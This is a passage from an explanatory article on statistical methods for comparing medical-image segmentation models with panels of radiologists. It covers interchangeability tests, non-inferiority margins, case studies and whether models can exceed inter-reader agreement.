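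The estimate for the whole test set is the average of d over the scans. The 95% confidence interval is

mean of d ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of d) / √n

where n is the number of scans. Alternatively, the bootstrap described earlier gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. (The manuscript prints the formula without the division by √n, but the intervals it reports are far too narrow for that to be what Hu and colleagues computed.)

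Like a paired comparison of two models, d largely cancels out the effect of a hard scan. No reader is scored against their own outline, which avoids the self-inclusion problem. Using d also requires no consensus method or cutoff for a good Dice score.

### How the test behaved in simulations

Hu and colleagues checked the test on artificial data, where they knew whether the model differed from the readers. In one set of simulations, they drew Dice scores directly from chosen probability distributions, for 400 images and two or three readers. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 1,288 combinations of settings. When the model truly agreed with the readers as well as they agreed with one another, the test wrongly found a difference in about 5% of datasets, which is the intended rate. When the true difference was 0.05, the test missed it in fewer than 4% of datasets in the settings they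 report in detail.

Scores drawn like this may not be correlated the way real ones are, so in a second set the researchers distorted circles by stretching them, shifting them and adding spikes. The distorted circles imitated the outlines of three to nine readers and a model on 100 to 750 images. The model's distortions sometimes followed the same pattern as the readers' and sometimes a different one. The false alarm rate averaged 6.5% and ranged from 3% to 10% depending on the pattern. When the patterns differed, the test missed the difference in 7% of datasets on average, but this rate varied widely.

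Most of the misses happened when the two patterns produced nearly the same Dice scores. For example, the score was 0.88 between readers whose outlines varied by up to 5% in size and 0.87 between those whose outlines varied by up to 10%. Hu and colleagues reasonably regard such small differences as unimportant in practice. Still, the result shows that the test measures the amount of disagreement between a model and the readers, but not the kind.

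### A lung nodule model and four radiologists

Hu and colleagues also applied the test to a real model that outlines lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They trained the model on the majority vote of four radiologists' outlines and tested it on 124 images, each from a different patient outside the training set.

The radiologists' mean Dice score with one another was 0.762, and the model's mean score with the radiologists was 0.690. The interchangeability difference was 0.072, with a bootstrap 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.087, so the model agreed with the radiologists clearly less than they agreed among themselves. The Williams index for the same figures is 0.91. Hu and colleagues built the model only to illustrate the method, and they caution against drawing conclusions about such networks in general from this result.

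Pairing the scores made the interval much narrower. The standard deviation was 0.094 for the radiologists' scores and 0.117 for the model's. If these figures describe variation between images, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would have given a margin of error of about 0.026 instead of 0.014.

The test set contains only nodules on which every pair of radiologists overlapped by at least one pixel, so the result doesn't cover disagreement about whether there was a nodule at all. The scans also come from the public collection in which radiologists could revise their outlines after seeing one another's marks. That probably raised their agreement, whereas the test assumes they worked independently. The model may therefore be somewhat closer to radiologists working alone than 0.072 suggests.

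### Distances, and a tool from the regulator

The formula works with any measure of disagreement between two outlines. *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the Hausdorff distance. The result is in units of distance, and a positive value means that the model's outline is further from the readers' outlines than the readers' outlines are from one another.

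They repeated the distorted-circle simulations with two to nine readers and 100 to 500 images. The false alarm rate stayed near 5% in most settings. In some settings, either the Dice or the Hausdorff version often missed a difference that the other caught, so it makes sense to report both. Anyone who does should decide beforehand which one they will base their claim on, because having two chances to pass makes a lucky pass more likely.

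In May 2026 the FDA released the Dice version as a tool called SegAgree, listed in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. For each image, the user supplies the Dice scores for every pair of readers and for the model with every reader. The tool returns the mean difference and its 95% interval. The FDA intends it mainly for borderline results, where a score against a merged reference is hard to interpret without an agreed cut-off.

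The tool takes scores, not outlines, so its output doesn't show whether the readers worked independently or corrected the model's draft. Correcting the draft would raise the readers' agreement both with each other and with the model, making the difference between the two hard to interpret.

### The interval covers new patients, not new readers

The test treats the readers as fixed, a limitation listed in both papers and the catalogue. Like the intervals for inter-reader agreement, its confidence interval generalises to other patients but not to other radiologists.

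One poor reader can change the conclusion by lowering the panel's mean agreement. Suppose readers A, B and C score 0.85 with one another, but each scores 0.65 with reader D. The panel's mean agreement is 0.75. A model that scores 0.80 with A, B and C and 0.62 with D has a mean of 0.755, so its interchangeability difference is −0.005, and it appears to match the panel. Without D, the readers' mean agreement is 0.85 and the model's is 0.80, so the difference is 0.05.

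Leaving out each reader in turn and recomputing the difference shows whether the result depends on one person. Using the same calculation to decide whom to remove is riskier. In the prostate study, the investigators treated an observer as an outlier if agreement rose when they left that observer out. Nearly every panel will have an outlier by this rule, because dropping the least typical reader almost always raises agreement, even if all the readers are competent.

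The standard for the model can also be too high if the readers agree unusually well. Hu and colleagues advise against picking experts who draw almost identically, for example because they all trained at one institution, since radiologists elsewhere would not agree so well. They consider treating a small panel as fixed to be common and perhaps not a major concern. This is reasonable with three or four readers, who are too few to show how radiologists in general vary. But the claim should then refer only to that panel, for example by saying that the model agreed with these four readers about as well as they agreed with one another.

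### What an average hides

A model can have an interchangeability difference of zero and still make serious errors. In the running example, a model that marks all 1,200 voxels and another 62 voxels of healthy tissue that no reader would include averages 0.922 against the readers, the same as their agreement with each other. Drawing the border consistently raises its average enough to offset the false tissue.

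Averages over patients can hide failures in the same way. Suppose readers agree at 0.80 on every scan. A model that scores 0.85 on 90 scans and 0.35 on the other ten also averages 0.80. A hospital would want to know about those ten patients, so organisers should publish the distribution of d and look at the scans where it is largest.

Averaging a model's scores over readers can also hide that it matches one reader much better than the rest. A model might score 0.95 with the reader whose outlines trained it and 0.75 with the others. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, which concerns a layer at the back of the eye, sets a stricter rule. A method is level with a group of experts only if it agrees with each of them at least as often as they agree among themselves. A model that matches only one reader would fail this test. The rule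 is demanding, though, because a competent human would often fail it when compared with the least typical member of the panel.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Finding no statistically significant difference between a model's scores and the readers' scores does not show that the model is as good as a reader, though many papers conclude that it does. The test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small or noisy study seldom provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, even when it is false. Hu and colleagues make the same point about their own test, where an interval that includes zero means only that the data did not establish a difference.

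If d has a standard deviation of 0.08, which is about what the lung nodule results imply, the 95% margin of error with 12 scans is 0.051. A test of a model that is truly 0.05 worse than the readers would then find "no significant difference" about half the time, and more often with fewer scans.

*Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities* reports a mean Dice score for the dead core of the tumour of 0.72 between readers and 0.68 for the network, with medians of 0.88 and 0.81. The paper calls the two equivalent because the P value was above 0.05. They may be, but the network scored 0.04 lower on average and 0.07 lower at the median, which is hardly evidence of equivalence.

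In an early BraTS result, six algorithms had scores for the actively growing part of the tumour that did not differ significantly from the agreement between readers, even though the readers' median agreement was 0.77 and the best of the six algorithms averaged 0.61. Complete misses in three scans lowered that average. Such misses also make the scores more variable, so a significant difference is harder to find.

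Other studies state the faulty logic openly. *A fast and fully-automated deep-learning approach for accurate hemorrhage segmentation*, on bleeding in the brain, compares agreement among three experts with agreement between the program and each expert. It treats the program as performing at expert level if the two sets of values come from the same distribution. That would follow if the distributions were known to be the same, but a statistical test can't show this; it can only fail to find a difference. Each set held 30 values from just ten images, so the test could miss even a sizeable difference.

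### Setting a margin in advance

To show that a model is about as good as the readers, researchers have to set a margin, which is how much worse the model could be before the difference matters. If the upper end of the interval for the interchangeability difference is below the margin, the model is non-inferior, meaning that it is not worse than the readers by more than the margin. To claim equivalence, researchers also need the lower end to be above minus the margin. SegAgree reports the interval, so anyone can apply a margin to its output. With a margin of 0.05, researchers would interpret four results as follows.

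| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.03 | Non-inferior |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Slightly worse than the readers, but non-inferior |
| −0.04 to 0.08 | No significant difference, and no conclusion |
| 0.058 to 0.087 | Worse than the readers by more than the margin |

The lung nodule model in the last row would have passed with a margin of 0.10. This is why the margin, like the readers, the scans and the measure, has to be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

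*Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT within 16-hours* is one of the few studies to state its margins. The investigators trained a model on one expert's outlines and compared it with two other experts on 32 scans, so it was not tested against the expert it had learned from. They allowed the model's agreement with the experts to fall short of the experts' agreement with each other by up to 0.20 on measures that run from 0 to 1, 3 ml on volume and 3 mm on distance.

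A margin of 0.20 is very generous for a Dice score. The lung nodule model would pass easily, and so would the model in the running example that leaves out the whole border. The investigators based the margin on how much agreement between their experts varied, which averaged 0.19. But the comparison already allows for disagreement, because it measures the model against the experts' agreement with each other and not against a perfect score of 1.0. Widening the margin as well counts much of the same disagreement twice, and makes the test easiest to pass where the experts are least consistent.

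It is better to base the margin on the error that would matter to whoever uses the outline. As worked out earlier, a uniform gap of d millimetres lowers the Dice score by about 3d/(2a) for a tumour of radius a. If a radiotherapy planner could tolerate an extra half millimetre all the way round, the margin would be about 0.04 for a tumour of 20 mm radius, but 0.15 for one of 5 mm. A single Dice margin is therefore stricter for small tumours than for large ones. Organisers can set a separate margin for each size group, or state it as a distance, which is easier to justify to a doctor.

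The margin also determines how many scans the study needs. For an 80% chance of success, the number is approximately

n = 7.8 × s² / (M − D)²

where s is the standard deviation of d, M is the margin and D is the true difference. With s = 0.08 and a margin of 0.05, a model that truly equals the readers needs about 20 scans, and a model that is 0.02 worse needs about 56. Tightening the margin to 0.02 raises the first figure to about 125. Every one of these scans needs outlines from at least two readers.

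### Children's brain tumours: 0.85 against 0.86

In *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation*, Piffer, Buchner and colleagues (2025) trained nnU-Net on MRI scans of 121 children and tested it on 53 others. The mean Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.85, which they describe as comparable to human variability (0.86).

The two figures come from different sets of scans. The 0.86 is based on 20 children, drawn from both the training set and the test set, whose tumours two radiologists outlined independently. Piffer and colleagues put all the poor-quality scans into the training set, so the model was not tested on any of them, but the 20 children's scans may include some.

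The model and the readers are also scored against different references. The model's score is its overlap with a curated outline, which one doctor drew under supervision and two neuroradiologists then checked and corrected. The readers' scores come from comparing single outlines with each other.

It is also unclear what the 0.86 represents. The median agreement between the two radiologists ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across the five tumour types, and was 0.83 or lower for four of them. An overall figure of 0.86 is hard to reconcile with that unless it includes each radiologist's agreement with their own repeat outlines. If the figures are taken at face value, the model is slightly behind the readers overall but ahead of them on every tumour type.

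Chance alone could explain either result. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, so the 95% margin of error for its mean is about 0.06, not counting any uncertainty in the readers' figure. Given these data, the model could match the radiologists on whole tumours or fall several points short of them.

The model found whole tumours easier to outline than their parts. Its mean score was 0.75 on the part of the tumour that lights up with contrast agent. For ependymomas, one of the five tumour types, its median score on that part was 0, compared with 0.60 between the radiologists, although only six test patients had an ependymoma. For cysts, the radiologists' median agreement was 0.72, while the model's median score was 0 and its mean was 0.26. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because only about 30% of the children had a cyst, and falsely marking even a few voxels in a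 child without one gives a score of 0. But experts who rated the outlines from 1 to 4 also gave the cysts only about 2, compared with 3.5 for the main tumour region. Piffer and colleagues acknowledge the poor result for cysts but still describe the model's performance on the whole tumour and its parts as human-like, which the evidence doesn't support for cysts.

The researchers could run a fairer test with the outlines they already have by scoring the model against each radiologist on the double-read scans not used for training. If the 20 double-read scans were drawn proportionally from the training and held-out scans, only about six qualify, so a firm answer would need more double-read scans.

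### Breast cancer before and after chemotherapy

Tareke, Payan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic computation of breast cancer biomarkers from multiple 18F-FDG PET image segmentation*, used the same scans to compare the model with an expert and two experts with each other. The experts independently outlined breast tumours on PET scans of 12 patients, taken before treatment and after the first course of chemotherapy. The main scores use the first expert's outlines as the reference. The model scored 0.89 before treatment and 0.78 after the first course, while the experts scored 0.92 and 0.88 with each other. Tareke and colleagues conclude that the model performs within the range of variability between observers.

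They also report the model's scores against the second expert, so it is possible to work out the interchangeability difference.

| Outlines compared | Dice before | Dice after | Hausdorff before | Hausdorff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and first expert | 0.89 | 0.78 | 3.5 mm | 5.0 mm |
| Model and second expert | 0.86 | 0.80 | 6.1 mm | 4.4 mm |
| The two experts | 0.92 | 0.88 | 4.0 mm | 4.0 mm |
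| Interchangeability difference | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.8 mm | 0.7 mm |

The Hausdorff distances before treatment show why the model has to be compared with every reader. The distance was 3.5 mm between the model and the first expert, 6.1 mm between the model and the second, and 4.0 mm between the two experts. The model's average of 4.8 mm is worse than the distance between the experts, but a comparison with the first expert alone would have made the model look better.

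Calculating the interval for the Dice difference, d, requires each patient's scores, but the published standard deviations are enough to find the widest it could be. The standard deviation of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. After the first course of chemotherapy, these were at most 0.04 for the model's average over the two experts and 0.01 for the experts, so the standard deviation of d is at most 0.05. With 12 patients, the margin of error is at most 0.032, and the interval is no wider than 0.058 to 0.122. The model was therefore clearly worse than the experts at that point, and would fail a margin of 0.05. Before treatment, the same calculation gives an interval from about 0 to 0.09, which neither establishes a difference nor rules out a substantial one.

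This assumes that the published spreads are standard deviations. A spread of 0.01 is very small for Dice scores on faint tumours. If the figures are standard errors instead, the worst-case interval after treatment would include zero, but a difference of 0.09 would still not be evidence that the model matches the experts.

The drop makes sense medically, because chemotherapy reduces the tracer uptake that makes a tumour stand out, and the model had learned mostly from scans taken before treatment. Tareke and colleagues adapted it with only 15 later scans. When the tumours faded, agreement among the experts fell by 0.04, while the model's agreement with them fell by about 0.09. The weaker result is more relevant to doctors, because the later scan is meant to measure how the tumour has responded.

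### Abdominal regions and five other scans

Some cancers spread across the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen. Surgeons measure the spread by dividing the abdomen into 13 regions and scoring the largest tumour in each. In *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Peritoneal Cancer Index Regions from CT Imaging*, Gort, Ewals and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline these regions on CT, not the tumours themselves. Their best model averaged 0.82 on 62 scans, which the summary describes as approaching the agreement between observers, 0.88.

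The human figure comes from five other scans, each outlined by three clinical researchers. These researchers had helped develop the definitions of the regions, so they probably agreed better than most radiologists would. Gort and colleagues acknowledge that the scans were different, and they also ran the model on these five. It again scored 0.82, so the choice of scans doesn't explain its shortfall of 0.06.

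The two scores may still come from different kinds of comparison. According to the methods section, the human score comes from comparing each researcher's outline with the union of the other two. According to the results section, the model's score is an average over the three individual outlines, although the table heading calls it a score against the observers' consensus. In the running example, a reader scores 0.940 against the union of two others but 0.922 against one of them, so the difference in method alone could put the model 0.018 behind. If the readers marked less of the border, the bias would favour the model instead. Scoring every pair of outlines on the five scans in the same way would remove the doubt.

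Five scans also leave a wide margin of error. The best estimate is that the model falls short of the researchers by 0.06. If the differences between scans have a standard deviation of 0.06, the margin is 0.07, and the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.13. Because this interval includes zero, a significance test would find no significant difference between the model and the researchers.

The overall average hides large differences between regions. In the pelvis, the model scored 0.88 and the researchers 0.89. In the last part of the small bowel, the model scored 0.75 and the researchers 0.89, and the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance was 76 mm for the model and 15 mm for the researchers. Gort and colleagues conclude that the model approaches human variability in several regions, which is a fairer description than the single figure in the summary. Anyone who wants to use the model should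 look at the four small-bowel regions separately, because its average shortfall there was 0.105, compared with 0.037 in the other nine regions.

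## What it means when a model agrees with readers better than they agree with each other

The interchangeability difference can be negative, meaning that a model's outlines match the readers' more closely than the readers' outlines match one another. Many people think this is impossible because they regard inter-reader agreement as the ceiling for any model. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the ceiling claim in widely cited papers, university lectures and slides by the writers of a standard textbook. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents in images of the sea, still describes the disagreement between its two experts as a ceiling on what its strictest scores can measure.

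### How a model can outscore the readers

The running example is enough to disprove the claim. When readers mark each border voxel with probability 0.7, two of them share 996 of their 1,080 voxels on average and score 0.922 against each other. A model that always marks the whole border draws 1,200 voxels. These include everything a reader marked, so the two outlines share 1,080 voxels and the score is

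2 × 1,080 / (1,200 + 1,080) = 0.947

No outline drawn without seeing the reader's can expect a higher score. If a model marks the core and k of the border voxels, it gets

Dice = 2 × (800 + 0.7k) / (1,880 + k)

| Border voxels marked | Expected Dice score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 |
| 200 | 0.904 |
| 280 | 0.922 |
| 400 | 0.947 |

The score rises all the way to k = 400. Leaving out a core voxel or adding healthy tissue would lower it. Varying the outline at random doesn't help either, because the model then gets the average score of the outlines it draws, which can't exceed the score of the best one.

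Consistency alone gives no advantage. A model that always marks the same 280 border voxels scores 0.922, the same as a reader. The better model scores higher because it makes the readers' most common choice at every voxel. It disagrees with a reader about a border voxel only when that reader leaves the voxel out, which happens 30% of the time. Two readers disagree 42% of the time because either may depart from the common choice.

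Training pushes a network towards that common choice, because nothing in the image predicts a reader's random departures from it. Richie and colleagues simulated this with two annotators who sorted items into two classes. Both followed the same rule, but it gave only a probability for each class, so they often disagreed. A simple model learned from 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator. On new items, the model's average F1 score, which has the same formula as the Dice score, was 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other.

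Richie and colleagues then made the task more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds, making their choices less random, hiding some of their information from the model, and adding noise to the model's answers. The model still agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other in 46 of 54 combinations of these settings. Most of the exceptions occurred when the model lacked important information and its answers were noisy. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier search that found 20 real language-processing systems, reported in six papers, that beat inter-annotator agreement.

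People probably still treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling on a model's score because it does predict that score. In the simulations, the model tended to score higher in runs where the annotators agreed more (correlation 0.48).

### Where the real ceiling is

Disagreement between readers limits a model's score, but the limit is higher than inter-reader agreement. Suppose two readers differ on 168 voxels. At each of those voxels, the model must disagree with one of them. Its disagreements with the two readers therefore add up to at least 168 voxels, an average of 84 each. For any number of readers, a model's average disagreement with them is at least half their average disagreement with each other.

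The same limit holds for one minus the Jaccard index. If every pair of readers has a Dice score of 0.80, their Jaccard index is 0.67, and the model's average Jaccard index can be at most 0.83, equivalent to a Dice score of 0.91. If a paper reports a higher figure, the model and the readers must have been scored on different scans or against different references, or the figure is wrong.

Few models could reach that limit, because they would usually need to know the readers' choices in advance. Organisers can estimate a more realistic ceiling from the average map of the readers' outlines. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) gives a short program for this. The program sorts the voxels from most to least often marked, calculates the Dice score for the top voxel, the top two and so on, and chooses the set with the highest score as the outline.

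With few readers, the estimate is too high because the outline is fitted to those readers' random choices. In the running example with three readers, the best outline is their majority vote, which scores 0.962 against them, whereas no model's expected score against a new reader can exceed 0.947.

### When the Dice score rewards drawing too much

Some of a model's lead over the readers can come from the way the Dice score rewards including doubtful voxels, as described earlier. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* that the optimal probability threshold for including a voxel is half the best achievable Dice score. That threshold is 0.474 in the running example. The border voxels have a probability of 0.7 and would also pass a majority vote, so this effect doesn't contribute to the model's lead in that example.

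The situation is different for a tumour with a small core and a wide, doubtful border. Suppose the core has 200 voxels and the border has 1,000, and each reader marks each border voxel with probability 0.4.

| Outline scored against a reader | Size | Voxels in dispute | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 200 | 400 | 0.500 |
| Another reader | 600 | 480 | 0.600 |
| Core and whole border | 1,200 | 600 | 0.667 |

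The best achievable score is 0.667, so any voxel with a probability above 0.333 is worth marking. The model that marks everything scores 0.067 higher than the readers. But its outline is twice the size of a typical reader's, and it disagrees with a reader about more voxels than another reader would. A doctor who used it to measure the tumour would get a volume that hardly any radiologist would support.

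Nordström and colleagues found the same effect in real outlines. For lung nodules outlined by four experts, the outline with the highest Dice score was on average 1.43 times as large as the experts' mean volume, and at most 4 times as large. A nodule marked by only one of the four experts would give a ratio of 4, because the outline with the best Dice score includes everything that expert marked, while the mean volume counts the other three as zero. For the prostate, which has a clearer edge, the ratio was 0.98.

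Anyone who reports that a model beats inter-reader agreement should also report how its tumour volumes compare with the readers'. If the model consistently outlines larger volumes than they do, the number of disputed voxels will show whether it is actually closer to them.

### Peak Ground Truth

Kofler and colleagues call the point past which a higher score no longer means a better model Peak Ground Truth. They suggest estimating it with inter-reader agreement as the lower bound and intra-reader agreement as the upper bound. In their view, a model that exceeds intra-reader agreement has started to fit the noise in the annotations.

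The running example shows that a model can exceed the upper bound. If a reader outlines the same tumour twice with the same habits, the second outline scores 0.922 against the first. Both bounds are then 0.922, but the model scores 0.947 without having seen either outline. Richie and colleagues make the same point about their first simulation, in which the two annotators followed the same rule and so could equally be one person labelling everything twice.

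The bounds can also come out in the wrong order, as they would in the lung PET-CT study described above, where two experts agreed with each other better than with their own earlier outlines.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier which outscores a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. It can learn annotators' habits if the same people outlined the training and test scans, but not random slips in test outlines it has never seen. Developers can also unintentionally fit noise by trying many versions on one test set and keeping the best. If the scores of 20 equally good versions differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best will score about 0.009 above their average.

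The idea of a turning point seems sound, but the proposed bounds don't reliably locate it. Kofler and colleagues acknowledge that finding it exactly would require a measure of real-world performance, and that systematic errors make both bounds too high. A score above intra-reader agreement is a good reason to check for shared annotators, leaked test scans and repeated testing. If none of these is found, the model may be making the readers' most common choice.

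### From closer agreement to "better than experts"

Even if a model does agree with the readers better than they agree with one another, we must accept four statements to conclude that it outlines tumours better than experts do.

| Statement | Can a benchmark with several readers test it? |
|---|---|
| The model agrees with the readers more than they agree with one another | Yes, if both comparisons use the same scans and single outlines |
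| The model draws what these readers typically draw | Yes, by checking volumes and each reader's score separately |
| What the readers typically draw is closer to the tumour than a single reader's outline | No |
| These readers, working under these conditions, represent experts in general | Only partly, from how the organisers chose and instructed them |

The claim can already fail at the second statement, as with the lung cancer model that scored highly when compared with the expert whose outlines it was trained on. Only the third statement needs outside evidence, because averaging readers' outlines reduces their random errors but keeps the errors they share.

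In the running example, the agreement scores are 0.947 for the model and 0.922 for the readers wherever the tumour really ends. The scores against the true tumour depend on whether the border is diseased:

| True extent of the tumour | Model that marks everything | Typical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Core and border, 1,200 voxels | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Core only, 800 voxels | 0.800 | 0.851 |

The model is better than the readers if the border is tumour, but worse if the border is only swelling that most readers mistake for tumour, because the model then makes that mistake every time and the readers make it 70% of the time. Adding more readers with the same tendency, however many, would not show whether the border is tumour.

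Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out when agreement alone can show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. They consider tasks where each item has one correct label that nobody can observe. The average annotator's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the annotators' average agreement (counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 1), and the model's accuracy is at least its agreement with their majority vote. The model is therefore better than the average annotator if its agreement with the majority vote is higher than that square root. Using this test, they concluded that several language models were very probably superhuman at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

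The test assumes that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. It also assumes that when the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. Since a voxel has only two possible labels, this second assumption requires the model to be right about at least half of the voxels that the vote gets wrong. That condition is hard to meet for a model trained on outlines by similar readers.

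The border voxels show what happens when the second assumption fails. Two readers agree on 58% of them, so with many readers the limit on the average reader's accuracy is √0.58 = 0.76. The model agrees with the majority vote on practically all of them, so it passes the test whether or not the border is tumour. If the border is not tumour, the model passes despite getting every border voxel wrong.

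A model can also be better than the readers without agreeing closely with them. Suppose the tumour extends through the border and into another 200 voxels that no reader can recognise. A perfect model would mark all 1,400 voxels, but a benchmark based on the readers' outlines would count those 200 as errors. The model would score 2 × 1,080 / (1,400 + 1,080) = 0.871 against the readers, below their 0.922 with one another.

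### Asking radiologists which outline is better

Instead of using overlap scores, researchers can ask experts to rate two outlines without telling them who drew each one. Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2020) did this with 100 brain tumour scans in *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors*. Each of 20 neuroradiologists saw 20 scans with the model's outline and a human outline side by side, in random order, and rated both from 0 to 10. Over the 400 comparisons, the model's outlines averaged 7.31 and the human outlines 6.97.

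The human outlines came from trained technicians, and the supervisor who checked them was not a certified neuroradiologist. When two technicians had outlined a scan, the researchers kept only the overlap, and when more had, they took a majority vote, so some of the human outlines were composites that no technician had drawn. The result therefore shows that the model did slightly better than this technician workflow, not that it did better than radiologists.

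The difference is also less certain than the published p-value (below 0.00007) suggests. Four radiologists rated each scan, so the 400 comparisons aren't independent. If the calculation treated them as independent, and the four radiologists had given identical ratings to each scan, the correct p-value would be about 0.05. The correct value is probably between the two.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the model outperformed the people who outlined its training scans because training smooths out their mistakes. The extreme cases partly fit this explanation. In the scan where the model most outscored the technician, the technician had failed to mark the brightly enhancing core of the tumour. But in the scan where the technician most outscored the model, the model had missed extensive enhancing areas. Either failure would matter more to a patient than the average difference of 0.34 points.

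Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues (2021), in *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?*, used a stronger human standard, the BraTS reference outlines, which several experts had refined over years. Fifteen radiologists rated outlines on 24 patients' scans from one to six stars. They also rated one scan with deliberately faulty outlines, included to check that they were paying attention.

| Source of the outline | Average stars |
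|---|---|
| Seven algorithms merged | 4.79 |
| Best single algorithm | 4.71 |
| Human reference | 4.47 |
| Randomly chosen competition entries | 4.04 |

The radiologists preferred the best algorithms' outlines to the human reference, but they preferred the human reference to a typical entry's outlines. An algorithm with a perfect Dice score in this experiment would have reproduced the human reference, which the radiologists rated lower than the best algorithms' outlines.

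When asked about their ratings, the radiologists repeatedly mentioned how well the outline followed the visible contour. Their ratings of the human and algorithm outlines were closest in the horizontal view, in which people usually draw. Drawing one slice at a time can easily leave an edge that looks ragged from the side, so some of the preference may be for smoothness. The radiologists also saw only three flat views of each tumour. Kofler and colleagues suggest that training averages out random human errors but keeps systematic ones, which is how the model in the running example beats its readers.

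Blind ratings can detect slips and careless drawing, because a radiologist who sees a missed area usually recognises it. They are much less useful for errors that all radiologists share. If most radiologists wrongly believe that a border is tumour, they will rate the outline that includes it higher.

### Ovarian cancer and a modest Dice score

A model can also get a low Dice score even when experts judge its outlines to be about as good as a person's. In *AUGMENT*, McCague, Buddenkotte and colleagues tested a model that outlines ovarian cancer that has spread through the abdomen. Its mean Dice score was 0.72 for disease in the pelvis and ovaries and 0.64 for disease in the omentum, a layer of fatty tissue in front of the bowel.

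Three trainee radiologists each outlined nine scans and corrected the model's outlines on other scans. A senior radiologist then compared three unlabelled outlines for each of the 27 scans and scored them from 0 to 7. The trainees averaged 3.22 on their own and 4.59 when they corrected the model's outlines, which also took 57% less time. The model alone scored slightly higher than the trainees alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.46).

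McCague and colleagues conclude that the model and the radiologists outlined tumours equally well. A test that finds no difference can't establish that, especially with 27 scans and no equivalence margin set in advance. The result also depends on one judge, who had reviewed the outlines used as ground truth for the model's Dice score. If the same person reviewed the training outlines, the model may have learned the judge's own preferences. The evidence is better for the combination of trainee and model, which came first or joint first on 19 of the 27 scans.

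A second experiment tested whether people could tell if a human or the model had drawn an outline. Twenty people, from medical students to specialist consultants, looked at 80 scans, half of them outlined by the model. The groups guessed correctly 60% to 67% of the time, so hiding the labels didn't fully hide the source. Participants rated the model's outlines higher when they thought a human had drawn them, which McCague and colleagues interpret as bias against AI. But people may instead have guessed "AI" because an outline looked poor. Telling raters a randomly chosen source for each outline would distinguish between the two explanations.

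### Raters disagree too

Experts also disagree when they rate outlines instead of drawing them. In one experiment, eight cancer and imaging specialists graded a model's outlines on 60 brain scans taken after glioblastoma surgery, with four specialists grading each scan. Their grades, on a four-point scale, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Specialists who graded the same scans twice mostly repeated their grades, so they seem to have held different standards for an acceptable outline.

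The doctors' average grades also correlated only weakly with the Dice score (Kendall's tau 0.23). Inconsistent grades weaken any correlation, but the same averages correlated more strongly with the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (0.51). A stray region far from the tumour hardly changes the Dice score, but it changes this distance a lot and is easy for a doctor to notice.

Side-by-side comparisons partly correct for raters' different standards, since a strict rater marks both outlines down. A study can also use several raters per scan and report how well they agree. Some of the outlines should come from the kind of reader named in the claim. For a claim about senior radiologists, the technicians' and trainees' outlines don't meet that requirement.

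Hospitals now collect many ratings of outlines during routine work. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) reports ratings for 396 sets of AI outlines of healthy organs that radiotherapy should spare. The first reviewers judged that 15.9% of the sets needed no changes, 64.4% minor ones, 16.2% moderate ones and 3.5% major ones. These figures are useful for planning staff time, but they don't show how AI compares with people, because the reviewers knew whether they were checking AI or manual outlines. Also, dosimetrists, who plan the radiation dose, reviewed many of the AI outlines first, while only oncologists reviewed the manual ones.

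Specialists still disagree about what such evidence shows. In *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate* (Hope, Mundis and colleagues, 2025), one team argued that AI outlines are better than clinicians' because they vary less and follow guidelines more closely. The other team replied that consistency is different from accuracy, and that models make mistakes no person would, such as labelling an organ in a part of the body where it doesn't occur. Doctors also use information that isn't in the scan, including what they find on examination. A model could therefore match radiologists who see only the scan and still do worse than the doctor who treats the patient.

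### Evidence from tissue, dose and outcome

Tissue samples can test whether readers share an error. To compare a model with a reader, researchers need samples only from places where the two outlines differ, because a shared mistake counts equally against both. Suppose a model marks border tissue that readers often leave out, and a surgeon takes 50 samples from those disputed areas. If 35 contain tumour, the model was right about 70% of the samples, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. That would be direct evidence for the model, although samples from the same patient aren't fully independent and the interval should allow for that.

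The main difficulty is knowing exactly where each sample came from. If two outlines are 2 mm apart and the position of the sample is uncertain by 3 mm, the result is weak evidence for either outline. The method suits larger disagreements, such as whether a whole region is tumour or swelling. It can also be used only in patients who have surgery or a biopsy, whose tumours may differ from those of other patients. And a sample that contains no tumour cells doesn't rule out a few cells nearby.

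Dose studies test whether a difference between outlines would change the treatment. Researchers make a radiotherapy plan from each outline and calculate how much radiation the tumour and the healthy organs would receive. If every plan meets the hospital's criteria, as in the prostate study by Arjmandi and colleagues, the differences are probably tolerable in practice, but that doesn't show which outline was right. The result still depends on a reference outline, because someone has to decide where the tumour is before anyone can calculate the dose to it.

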